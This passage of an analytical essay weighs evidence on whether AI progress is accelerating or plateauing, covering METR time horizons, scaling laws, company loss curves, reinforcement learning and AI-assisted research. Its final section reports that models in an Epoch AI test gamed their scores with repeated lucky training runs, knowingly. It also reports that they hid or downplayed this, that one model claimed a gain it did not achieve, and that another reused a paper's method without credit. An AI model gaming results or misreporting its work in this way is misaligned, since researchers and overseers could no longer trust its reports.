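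The data constrained some estimates more than others. The straight-line version gives a doubling time of 4.3 months, with a range of 3.7 to 5.1, close to METR's own estimate. The power law could have shown growth slower than exponential, but it did not. So if a plateau is coming, it had hardly begun to show in early 2026. The author also tried a curve that rises to infinity on a definite date. The estimated date barely moved from the starting assumption, so the data contained almost no information about it.

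Newer results may eventually narrow the choice. At the pace METR reported in November, models would reach a time horizon of one working month around the middle of 2027. That is earlier than any date in the straight line's range but within the ranges for the power law and the quadratic. It would be decent evidence for faster-than-exponential growth if METR had not changed its tasks.

The same reanalysis shows that statistical choices can greatly change the estimated horizon even of a language model that already exists. It concludes that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long, because some tasks are much harder than others of the same length and pull the average success rate down. A statistician who works with METR had built a similar Bayesian model and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. One likely reason for the difference is that the two analyses handled tasks with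 only estimated human times differently. By the reanalysis's figures, correcting the horizons would delay forecast dates by no more than about a year or two, because the correction changes every language model's horizon by a similar factor.

### Testing curves on data they have not seen

Judging curves by how well they match the data they were fitted to favors the most flexible curve. A better method is to fit each curve to the earlier data and check its predictions against the later data. Epoch AI did this in April 2026 to test whether progress had accelerated.

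It used four measures of capability: the Epoch Capabilities Index, the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning puzzles. It fitted eight candidate curves to each measure. One was a straight line, meaning constant progress. Another had separate lines for reasoning models and for other models, and a third was a line that could change slope once. The remaining five bent upward, ranging from a barely noticeable bend to a hyperbola that becomes infinite on a specific date.

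For METR's horizons, Epoch AI fitted all eight curves to the models released up to January 2024 and measured how badly each curve predicted the later models. It then added the next model and repeated the process. It had decided beforehand to judge the curves mainly by their errors over the following six months. The conclusions held for all four ways it prepared the data, which included using only record-setting models and using only the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

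Separate lines for reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions on three of the four measures, the exception being WeirdML. Reasoning models started with a one-time jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. Several of the upward-bending curves did nearly as well on individual measures, so Epoch AI is confident that progress sped up but not about the exact rate.

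A single straight line predicted best on WeirdML, a test that gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers have not targeted such conditions in their reinforcement learning, so the gains seen elsewhere did not carry over. Another possibility is that the data from before reasoning models cover too short a period to reveal a change of slope.

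Part of the jump in METR's horizons may come from the tasks. On the January 2026 tasks, the horizon rose from about 5 minutes for GPT-4o (May 2024) to about an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025). That rise covers most of the range from 2 to 30 minutes, where Nguyen and Fithian found that longer tasks are hardly any harder for AI. The Epoch Capabilities Index and the mathematics index don't use how long tasks take people, and progress on them sped up too, so the acceleration itself is fairly secure, at least for programming and mathematics, which these three measures mostly cover.

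Epoch AI's study is the best of these analyses, but it doesn't answer whether gains will plateau. None of its eight curves has a ceiling. Some could have shown a slowdown that had already happened, but none could predict one, and the longest predictions reached only a year ahead. The winning curve is also consistent with Ge and colleagues' two-part account, in which a new technology arrives and improves everything for a while. They and Epoch AI both attribute the recent gains to reasoning, but no chart of those gains can show how much longer they will last.

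### Looking for the ceiling elsewhere

People who know where a curve will flatten usually know it from something other than the curve. *Large language models are not improving exponentially* discusses an exponential that very closely fits the scores of five models on GDPval, a benchmark of professional tasks. The essay calculates that this exponential would have passed 100% around April 21, 2026. The five points alone don't rule that out, but the score is a percentage, so growth has to slow first.

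In an epidemic, the limit depends on how many people can still catch the disease. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* describes how the air speed record rose as propellers and then several kinds of jet each improved until they reached their physical limits, and stopped rising when nobody had enough reason to pay for the next kind of engine. An engineer could have estimated each limit in advance, but a curve fitted to the propeller years would have given no information about jets. *Sigmoids behaving badly* similarly explains that the first buyers of a new product may behave so differently from everyone else that their purchases contain no information about the eventual size of the market.

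Someone who knows nothing about the causes of a trend can use a rule of thumb that the blog post calls Lindy's Law: a trend will probably last about as long again as it already has. If it has lasted T years, the chance that it ends within the next s years is s/(T + s). If the trend began in 2019, T = 7, and the chance that it ends is 22% within two years and 50% within seven. But the result depends on the start date, and choosing one requires an opinion about what is driving progress. If the relevant trend is the faster growth that began with reasoning models in September 2024, T is only a little over two years, and the chance that it ends within two more is nearly half.

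Both sides of this dispute say that a forecast requires knowing what drives progress in language models. Ge and colleagues write that the forecast depends on whether another breakthrough as large as reasoning is coming, and that only knowledge of the field can answer that. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* asks anyone who predicts a plateau to explain which ingredient will run out, and whether they have looked at how fast data centers are growing and algorithms are improving. The ingredient with the longest record is pretraining, where researchers have measured for years how much models improve with each increase in data and computing power.

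## Pretraining and the case for diminishing returns

A scaling law is a formula that predicts a model's pretraining loss from the resources its developers spend on training. For computing power, the usual form is:

L = E + A·C^(−α)

L is the loss and C is the amount of computing, usually counted in arithmetic operations (FLOP). E is the floor, the part of the loss that no amount of training can remove. If a text reports a coin toss, for example, even a perfect predictor can only give each result a probability of 50%. The rest of the loss, A·C^(−α), is the reducible part. Researchers estimate E, A and α from earlier training runs.

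The exponent α determines how quickly the reducible loss shrinks. The online textbook chapter *Scaling Laws* traces these formulas to a 2020 paper by Kaplan and colleagues. That paper put α near 0.05, so halving the reducible loss means multiplying the computing by 2^(1/0.05), or 2^20, which is about a million. Each tenfold increase removes about 11% of what is left:

| Computing | Reducible loss | Gain from the last tenfold increase |
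|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | |
| 10 | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| 100 | 0.79 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | 0.71 | 0.09 |
| 10,000 | 0.63 | 0.08 |
| 100,000 | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.50 | 0.06 |

Both sides of the dispute can use this table. On a chart with two logarithmic axes, the reducible loss falls in a straight line, and *Scaling Laws* describes how closely real training runs have followed such lines over many orders of magnitude. Developers rely on this when they fit the line to runs of small models and then commit a year of computing time to a large one. But the last row of the table takes 900,000 more units of computing than the row above it and reduces the loss by little more than half as much as the first nine extra units did.

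The factor of a million also depends on the 2020 paper's assumption that the loss has a floor of zero. Fitting the same data with a higher floor gives a larger exponent. If α were 0.15, halving the reducible loss would take only about a hundred times more computing, although there would be less reducible loss to begin with.

Better methods also reduce the computing needed to reach a given performance. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimate in *Algorithmic progress in language models* that this amount halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a wide 90% interval of 2 to 22 months. If a developer quadruples its computing every year and its methods improve at the eight-month rate, its effective computing (the actual amount multiplied by the gain in efficiency) grows about elevenfold a year and reaches a million times the starting level in under six years.

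Even then, the reducible loss falls by a constant percentage each year, about 11% with α at 0.05, so each year's drop is smaller than the last. The formula predicts a slowdown unless effective computing grows faster and faster, but it doesn't predict a wall. It also doesn't predict what a model can do at a given loss. After OpenAI published its loss record, the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked, in a post reproduced in Don't Worry About the Vase, that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss.

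### The slowdown of 2024 and 2025

In late 2024, news stories reported that larger training runs had disappointed the companies paying for them. In January 2025, Caputo warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) that governments were writing AI laws around a method of progress that "may be hitting a wall", while companies turned to reasoning instead.

One argument for diminishing returns was that training text would run out. A common rule for using computing efficiently is to enlarge the model and its training text at the same rate, so a hundredfold increase in computing calls for ten times as much text. The supply of good writing on the internet grows much more slowly.

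Two releases in 2025 seemed to confirm the slowdown. GPT-4.5, released in February, was larger and much more expensive to use than OpenAI's earlier models, and many people saw little improvement for the price. In August, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) called the new model "a significant leap in intelligence over all our previous models", but many users were as unimpressed as Newport.

The loss figures that OpenAI published later make both episodes easier to interpret. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives GPT-4.5's loss as about 0.876, compared with 0.902 to 0.904 for GPT-4o, o1 and o3. Pretraining a larger model had therefore lowered the loss, but a drop of 0.027 only raises the typical probability the model gives to the correct next piece of text from 40.5% to 41.6%, which is hard to notice in conversation.

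GPT-5 was a poor test of larger pretraining runs because its pretraining was probably little better than GPT-4's. The flat stretch in OpenAI's loss shows that the company released no better pretrained models in those years apart from GPT-4.5, but better ones may still have been possible.

### OpenAI's loss record

The record that Pachocki published on November 22, 2026, covers 13 models, starting with GPT-3.5. OpenAI measured their loss on the same sample of its own code, which it had kept out of their training. Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to the results, with a break in February 2026. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, 7.1 times as fast. They left out the model with the lowest loss, an internal one that OpenAI had not released.

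If the loss starts at 0.90, a year at the old pace would raise the typical probability of the correct next piece from 40.7% to 41.6%, while a year at the new pace would raise it to 47.5%.

The exact ratio is uncertain because few models come after the break and the result depends on how one draws the lines. METR gives a range of four to ten times, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report.

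The measurement itself may also be flawed. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI progress, worries that the curve's shape is an artifact, and OpenAI acknowledges that its sample of code is small. Don't Worry About the Vase, which reports both points, calls an artifact unlikely but raises another possible problem: OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into the pieces a model predicts, with GPT-4o. Suppose a file has 1,000 pieces and an average loss of 0.90 per piece, for a total of 900. If a new tokenizer cuts the same file into 900 longer pieces and the model predicts the file equally well, the average rises to 1.00. If OpenAI did not correct for this, the new tokenizer could have hidden real progress and made the early years look flatter than they were. The tokenizer change would not explain why the loss fell so quickly two years later.

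The choice of test text also matters. Raschka suggests that some future gains will come from unglamorous decisions, such as how much code to include in the training text. If a developer includes more code, its model's loss will probably fall faster on code than on ordinary prose. That is a real gain for anyone who wants a model to read code, but the drop in loss on code would overstate general progress.

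The new pace can't last indefinitely. If the loss was near 0.90 in February 2026, a steady fall of 0.156 a year would bring it to zero in late 2031, and it would reach its floor before then. Nobody knows where the floor is for this code. According to *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026), Pachocki names the floor as one of four difficulties with using loss as a common yardstick.

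### Why the loss began to fall faster

In a LessWrong comment in *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that the break needs no dramatic explanation. In gw's account, OpenAI failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years, then fixed the problems and applied two years of ordinary research at once, on computing power that had grown in the meantime. gw cites OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who described a model from around March 2026, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at the same time. That date is close to the break, and the five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 leave enough time for another very large training run, which outsiders estimate takes three to four months. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, but calls it the explanation that others have to beat.

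The scaling law gives a rough estimate of how much effective computing each pace requires. With the 2020 exponent and a floor of zero, one year at the old pace, from 0.90 to 0.878, requires 1.6 times as much, while one year at the new pace, from 0.90 to 0.744, requires 45 times as much. With a floor of 0.6 and an exponent of 0.15, the factors are 1.7 and about 130. The true values for OpenAI's code are unknown, but both versions make the earlier period look oddly slow, because better methods alone, at the eight-month rate, should have multiplied effective computing by 2.8 each year. A developer that also quadrupled its computing annually, but used neither gain for two years, could then increase its effective computing by a factor of 128.

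So the backlog is about the right size to explain the fast decline. If it is the main cause, the decline is a one-time catch-up and should slow when the backlog runs out.

Better algorithms are a second explanation, and they could keep the loss falling for longer. Anthropic has disclosed that it trained most of its 2026 Claude models with less than 10^26 FLOP, according to Faisal. That is far below outside estimates, which suggests that efficiency has improved more than people assumed. Some improvements also help only in very large runs. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a design that cuts computing by a tenth in a small run might cut it by three quarters in a run 100,000 times as large. A company that delays its large runs would then get several such gains at once, so this explanation overlaps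 with the backlog.

The third possibility is that AI systems now do enough of the research to speed it up, in which case the loss might keep falling or fall faster. The loss record can't distinguish this from the other two possibilities, because a better training method lowers the loss by the same amount whoever invented it. Results from a few more models would help, because if the loss keeps falling at the 2026 rate through 2027, a two-year backlog will no longer be enough to explain it.

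### Why other measures show no break in 2026

Neither the Epoch Capabilities Index nor METR's own capability index has the break in early 2026 that one might expect if pretraining improved so much then. The Epoch index did speed up, but Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the change to April 2024, when the best models' scores began to rise almost twice as fast. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024 and still active, points out that this change was specific to OpenAI's models. Progress in Anthropic's models sped up by a similar factor only in late 2025. OpenAI's capability scores therefore accelerated more than a year before improvement in its loss did.

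Three METR researchers proposed an explanation in a December 5, 2026 research note, which Techkoll summarizes. Models differ in how well they predict text and in how much they gain from writing longer answers. Greater gains from longer answers can raise benchmark scores while the loss barely changes. The mix of these two abilities in OpenAI's models has varied over time, and both indexes let models write long answers. If gains from longer answers slowed while gains from pretraining sped up, the indexes could have kept rising at about the same rate.

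METR presents this as a hypothesis, and its notes get less review than its reports. If it is right, a test that allows only very short answers should show a larger jump in 2026 than the indexes do.

The idea that two kinds of progress add up in the same score has some independent support. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov compared open-weight reasoning models. Among models with the same pretraining loss, scores on the Epoch index rose about half as fast as the best scores overall (52%, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%). The result was similar whether loss was measured on code or on web text. For these models, roughly half of recent progress came with better pretraining and half without it. Ivanov is unsure whether this also holds for the leading companies' closed models.

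### Anthropic's curve

On December 4, 2026, Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve, which runs from Claude 1 to the company's latest internal models. METR thinks Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, but the speedup is less clear than OpenAI's. Part of the difference may be that OpenAI's loss was fairly flat before 2026 while Anthropic's kept falling, as Techkoll reports. This fits the backlog explanation well, since a company that had kept improving its pretraining would have less to catch up on, but it doesn't rule out a real acceleration at both companies.

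The two companies' values can't be compared directly, because each measured its models on its own data and in its own units. The same model can have a much lower loss on repetitive configuration files than on original prose, so if one company reports 0.8 and the other 1.1, the first may have the better model or just the easier text. The shapes of the curves are also only roughly comparable, since the same improvement in a model may lower its loss more on one kind of text than on another. Larsen and colleagues think an outside body could solve this fairly easily by testing every company's models on one shared dataset.

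Kaplan published the curve partly to argue against relying on it. Pachocki had proposed that companies agree on limits, based partly on loss, and not cross them until they can understand and monitor AI behavior well enough. Faisal lists the figures that Kaplan used in reply, with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
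|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.902–0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.902–0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902–0.904 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A limit set between 0.876 and 0.902 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to put a lower bound on a model's capability but no upper bound. In a more extreme example from Larsen and colleagues, a model that never writes the letter Z would have infinite loss, because it gives zero probability to a letter that does occur, but it could still be extremely capable.

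If companies adopt such limits, a future plateau in the loss may be deliberate. In late November, Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by six weeks, citing concern about AI systems that improve themselves. Research could continue during a pause, and Larsen and colleagues warn that unused improvements would then build up and allow very fast progress once the limit ended. On a chart, that would look much like what gw thinks happened at OpenAI.

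### The case that scaling is meeting limits

Stanford's AI100 study published its third report on November 10, 2026, twelve days before OpenAI released its record. A panel of 12 experts, chaired by the Oxford computer scientist Michael Wooldridge, wrote it. Constantin reports that the panel credits scaling with the main advances of the past five years but thinks the approach is now running into trouble, because new, high-quality data are becoming scarce and the computing for the most advanced models costs too much.

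Text is in short supply, but developers can get more out of what they have. For *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on different combinations of public training methods and public text collections, using one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025. They compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks because loss is not a fair measure across different training texts. Better data cut the computing power needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and better methods by a factor of 3.7. The newer collections drew on wider searches of the web and better ways of extracting and filtering text.

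These experiments used at most 10^19 FLOP, a ten-millionth of 10^26, so the factors may be quite different for the largest models. The supply of good text also limits filtering. Still, the result weakens the argument that gains from data are running out because the supply of new text is running out.

Cost is the stronger of the panel's two reasons, because it follows from the scaling law. Suppose a training run costs one billion dollars. With α at 0.05 and no change in methods, a run that removes 11% of the reducible loss would cost ten billion, and one that also removes 11% of the remainder would cost a hundred billion. Investors would have to expect a return on that money, but the panel writes that "AI is not yet paying its way" and finds no sign of AI's economic impact in macroeconomic data or company returns. Investors could stop paying for larger runs long before the loss reaches its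 floor.

OpenAI's record doesn't refute this, because it shows loss by date rather than by cost. Raschka would therefore like to see the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis. If the points fell along the old line, the gain would have come from paying for much larger runs, and the panel's concern about cost would fully apply. If they fell well below it, better methods and data would explain much of the gain. That would be compatible with the panel's forecast that the next phase will depend on smarter algorithms, smaller models and more time to reason.

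## Reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and AI-assisted research

In Kaplan's figures, GPT-4o and o3 had nearly the same pretraining loss, but GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had 149. GPT-4.5 scored 137, which gives an idea of what pretraining alone could have achieved. According to *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, OpenAI scaled up pretraining by another factor of ten for GPT-4.5 and soon retired the model. Ten times the pretraining therefore added about 10 points, while o3's training after pretraining and its longer answers added 22.

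### Learning from automatic checks

Reinforcement learning needs a supply of tasks and a reliable way to score the results. In a typical coding task, the model tries to fix a bug, and another program then runs a set of tests. The reward is 1 if they all pass and 0 if any fail.

SemiAnalysis, a firm that researches chips and AI, describes a common version called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its reasoning model R1. The model makes several attempts at the same task, and GRPO compares each one with the rest of the group:

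advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If two of eight attempts pass, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each successful attempt gets an advantage of 1.73 and each failed one gets −0.58. Training makes the steps in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failed attempts less likely, in proportion to these advantages. If all eight attempts pass, or all eight fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from them. Developers therefore need tasks that the current model solves only some of the time, and harder ones as it improves.

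The model can learn to solve the task without being shown how. If attempts that double-check a calculation pass more often, the model will start to double-check calculations. Such habits can also help with other tasks. For example, according to SemiAnalysis, models became good at working out where a photo was taken, although developers had not explicitly trained them to do this.

Reinforcement learning uses a lot of computing power because the model has to write every attempt itself. A 10,000-word attempt may yield only a pass or fail, with no indication of which steps were responsible, whereas pretraining on a text of that length provides a correction for every word. Longer tasks yield even less information for the computing power used, because the model has to write more for each result.

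### What longer reasoning costs

A language model does roughly the same amount of computing for each word or part of a word it writes. If it has to answer immediately, a hard question gets no more computing than an easy one. Writing out intermediate steps lets the model do more computing and build on its earlier results, and reinforcement learning teaches it to use these steps well.

Accuracy tends to rise with the logarithm of the length of a model's reasoning, so each further gain of the same size costs several times as much as the last. For example, a model might answer 50% of questions correctly with one cent of reasoning each, 60% with ten cents and 70% with a dollar. A dollar is little to spend on one important question, but a code analysis tool that asks a question about each of 10,000 functions would cost $10,000 per scan instead of $100. It would probably have to save its longest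 reasoning for code that a cheaper check had already flagged.

Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, summarizes Epoch AI research which found that the price of a fixed level of performance is falling faster than the price of any other transformative technology in history. Meanwhile, the best models use more and more computing power on the hardest tasks. By some estimates, an hour of work by certain models already costs nearly as much as an hour of human work.

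These two trends are compatible. If the price of a given level of performance fell by 90% a year, a task that costs $1,000 today would cost $10 in two years, though a harder task might then cost $1,000 with the newest models. Falling prices also mean that a plateau in the best models would not immediately end improvement for users, because many could still switch to longer reasoning that they previously couldn't afford.

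### Why these gains might be temporary

Reinforcement learning grew quickly at first because it started from almost nothing. SemiAnalysis reported that companies were generally spending little on it compared with pretraining. If a company spends 100 units on pretraining, it can make reinforcement learning a hundred times larger without even doubling the total cost, but the next tenfold increase is very expensive:

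| Reinforcement learning | Total with pretraining | Increase in total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 | |
| 10 | 110 | 9% |
| 100 | 200 | 82% |
| 1,000 | 1,100 | 450% |

Once reinforcement learning uses half of all training compute, its compute use can't grow much faster than the total, which has historically grown three- to fourfold a year.

Rough estimates from the first reasoning models suggest that ten times as much reinforcement learning helped about as much as letting the model reason three times as long. By the same estimates, reasoning would have to become about 1,000 times as long to match a hundredfold increase in pretraining, which is roughly the difference between GPT-3 and GPT-4. Together, these estimates suggest that a gain of that size would take about a million times as much reinforcement learning, which would take ten years to reach at fourfold growth a year.

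In early 2026, some forecasters therefore expected the doubling time of METR's time horizon to return to about seven months by the end of the year. But in November, METR's measurements still implied a doubling about every 3.6 months, and Kinniment and colleagues describe the capabilities relevant to AI research as "improving rapidly". METR had changed its tasks, but that alone is unlikely to have hidden a slowdown to half the speed.

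The forecasters may still have been right about reinforcement learning. Pretraining improved faster in 2026, at least at OpenAI, and could have made up for smaller gains from reinforcement learning. Nobody outside the companies can separate the two effects, because the companies don't publish how much capability improves with each additional dollar spent on reinforcement learning. The calculation also assumes that the methods stay the same. Better tasks and more reliable tests would let a model learn more from the same number of attempts.

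### How better models speed up research

AI systems now help find those better methods. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, describes this as a loop in which a more capable model does more research work, this increases the total research effort, and that effort produces a still more capable model.

The loop could weaken at any stage. A model might write code quickly but choose poor experiments. Or it might suggest good experiments faster than the company can run them, because testing a new training method takes a lot of computing power. Research also gets harder as it advances, since people usually find the easy improvements first. If each improvement takes twice as much effort as the last, researchers who double the work they do every year will still find improvements at a constant rate.

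There is good evidence that AI has changed how researchers work, but much less evidence of how much this speeds up research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers each merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in an earlier baseline period. It adds that this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it counts lines of code and not their value. Kwa (2026), the lead author of METR's original time horizon study, calculates from the same figure that AI coding agents have at least doubled a researcher's output. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the calculation, which assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old.

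### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In 2026, Anthropic let METR look for this effect in its internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the arrangement. From August 12 to October 29, METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at the company. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR accepted free use of Anthropic's models but no payment.

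Its main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) puts the new trend on METR's chart at 29 points a year, which implies an earlier pace of about 15. At the new pace, scores rise by more in a year than the difference between GPT-4o and o3.

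The interval covers only part of the uncertainty. Other reasonable analyses of the scores give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from other developers gives 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations from METR for this lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the acceleration look larger than it was, or Anthropic may tune its models less to benchmarks than other companies do. METR settled on a speed-up of about two but would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3.

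The estimate also applies only to well-specified tasks, which a program or a language model can grade. METR warns that messier work may not have sped up as much (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Associated Press).

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's tentative guess that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. If the pace has risen from 1 to 1.9, AI would then account for about 0.7 of the 0.9 increase.

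Readers can't check that guess. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers move faster. METR could say that evidence was missing and whether its conclusions depended on it. Even people who saw everything disagreed about what it meant, since much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. The 1.9 is therefore a rough measurement, and outsiders have to take the 80%, which is an expert judgment, largely on trust.

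METR's reviewers also compared what Anthropic had published with what it had written privately. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in August the company publicly described AI as speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also considered a speed-up of more than two plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one leading indicator in that version.

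The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters only because Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling as a threshold if AI is plausibly the cause. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), by a METR researcher who did not work on the assessment, concludes that Anthropic has already crossed that threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) is more cautious about the models Anthropic had in mid-July. It agrees that the risk of catastrophe from them was low but finds it plausible that they had crossed the company's early warning threshold.

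### One speed-up for each company

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out that the pace of improvement roughly doubled at OpenAI in 2024 and at Anthropic only in late 2025, and suggests that the adoption of large-scale reinforcement learning may have caused both speed-ups. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's speed-up, because the agents of the time weren't good enough. If AI-assisted research had brought a second doubling on top of the first, the best models overall should now be improving about four times as fast as before 2024, but they aren't.

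On this reading, the industry's record is misleading because OpenAI led after its speed-up and Anthropic then led after its own. Combined revenue can appear to accelerate in the same way. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, estimates that OpenAI's revenue has been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. As Anthropic makes up more of the total, the total grows faster, even if neither company's growth speeds up.

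Mowshowitz replies to a related objection, that Anthropic made one large jump with its Mythos model and then continued at the old rate. The public models could fit that account, but the unreleased models in METR's chart don't. Adding recent models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 times to about 1.9 times. dprkay found that a compromise, with a jump at Mythos followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before, matched the chart quite well.

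This is a good answer to the single-jump theory, but it does little to rebut nostalgebraist, who agrees that the slope got steeper but disputes why. METR's finding on training compute is more relevant, since large-scale reinforcement learning uses a lot of compute. However, a company could move compute from pretraining to reinforcement learning without the total growing any faster. METR saw separate figures for each kind of training and may have ruled this out, but the public evidence doesn't show that it did.

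OpenAI's scores rose in a roughly straight line after its break, as one would expect from a new training method that a company adopts once. Anthropic's next models should help show whether AI-assisted research is driving its progress. If it is, and the effect compounds, Anthropic's yearly gain should rise well above 29 points. A steady 29 would favor nostalgebraist's explanation, though not decisively, because improvements get harder to find and even a constant pace may require more help from AI each year.

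### How much AI would have to help

Doubling the pace of progress takes much more than doubling the speed of researchers. Cotra's reasoning is that models improve through both better methods and more training compute. If each normally provides half of the progress and only methods speed up, methods have to improve three times as fast to double the overall pace. If methods provide two-thirds, they have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three times to allow for uncertainty about the speed-up and AI's share in it.

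Finding better methods in turn takes both researchers' labor and computing power for experiments. Cotra uses a simple economic model, known as Cobb-Douglas, in which the two matter equally:

research effort = √(labor × computing for experiments)

With the same computing, tripling the effort takes nine times as much labor, and doubling it takes four times. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten because several months of fast progress have already used up some of the easier ideas. This means each researcher works ten times as fast, doing ten days of work in one. Hiring ten times as many people would achieve less, because they would have to coordinate and would get in each other's way.

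Anthropic employees informally report that internal models make them about 12 times as productive, which is close to Cotra's figure. But such reports are weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and criticized its use of a staff survey, citing the small sample, the survey's framing and the difficulty of getting accurate answers to such questions.

The real uplift is therefore one of the most important unknowns in this dispute. If AI only triples researchers' output, the same formula gives 1.7 times the research effort. With methods responsible for half of progress, overall progress would be about 1.4 times as fast, which is also METR's estimate when it includes models from other companies. For AI to cause most of a doubling in the pace of progress, the uplift would have to be several times the lower bound Kwa calculated for coding agents in the spring.

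### Whether the loop can sustain itself

AI could double the pace of research without setting off runaway growth. Suppose each unit of progress speeds up research enough to produce k further units. Those k units produce k² more, which produce k³, and so on. If k is less than 1, the total, including the first unit, is 1/(1 − k). If k is 0.5, for example, one unit of progress from other sources eventually becomes two. If k is 1 or more, the total has no limit, and progress would continue even if every other source stopped.

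In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) estimates from the best available data that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times as strong to sustain itself. In these simplified terms, k is between 0.1 and 0.2, and the loop adds only 11% to 25% to progress from other sources. Naam expects AI to keep improving very rapidly by the standards of almost any other technology. But as progress gets harder, keeping up the same pace takes exponentially more resources, so better AI may be needed just to prevent a slowdown.

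Naam published this on September 27, nearly six weeks before METR's assessment, and argued there was no sign of runaway acceleration. The loop looks stronger on METR's figures. If AI's help accounts for 0.72 of a current pace of 1.9, it produces 38% of all progress, so k is about 0.4. With the lower speed-up of 1.4 and the same 80% share, k is 0.23, close to Naam's range. Both estimates are rough because they assume that the present pace has settled and that METR's guess about AI's share is right, but even the higher one is well below 1. Naam acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress and that better data could change the result.

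Davidson, who thinks a self-sustaining loop is more likely than Naam does, finds that METR's assessment strengthens the case for one. It is strong evidence that better models provide more research labor than expected, but weaker evidence that extra labor can make up for a shortage of computing. Anthropic's progress doubled without faster growth in training compute, so such a shortage hasn't made extra labor useless, though it could still keep progress from exceeding several times today's pace. METR saw no significant bottleneck for the next 12 months, but Anthropic removed its analysis of several possible ones. Davidson concludes that it "could still go either way".

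### A test of automated research

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes Epoch AI's test of whether models can do a whole research project without human help. Epoch AI asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a training method that would beat a strong existing one. Each model had 3,000 hours of time on a graphics processor, the kind of chip used to train AI, and no internet access. Epoch AI compared the results with a method in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes, taken from a recent paper that neither model had seen.

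Neither model came close to matching the human method's gain. By a generous assessment, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of it, but its method made training much slower. After adjusting for this, Epoch AI put the figure at 15%, and even that seemed to come from copying earlier methods. Fable 5's method did not improve performance, although Fable 5 claimed a gain in its write-up.

Both models inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs and benefiting from lucky scores, and their records show they knew this would have that effect. GPT-5.6 Sol's write-up did not mention the repeated runs, and Fable 5's mentioned them only in passing. A researcher using either model would have had to check everything, losing some of the time the model saved.

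Coming up with the idea was only part of the difficulty. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 came out while Epoch AI was preparing its results, and both showed signs of having memorized the paper. Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the published method, without mentioning its source, but still fell short of the original. Fable 5.1 tried the method but gave up after several failed experiments. Fable 5 did not match the published result even when given the paper's text.

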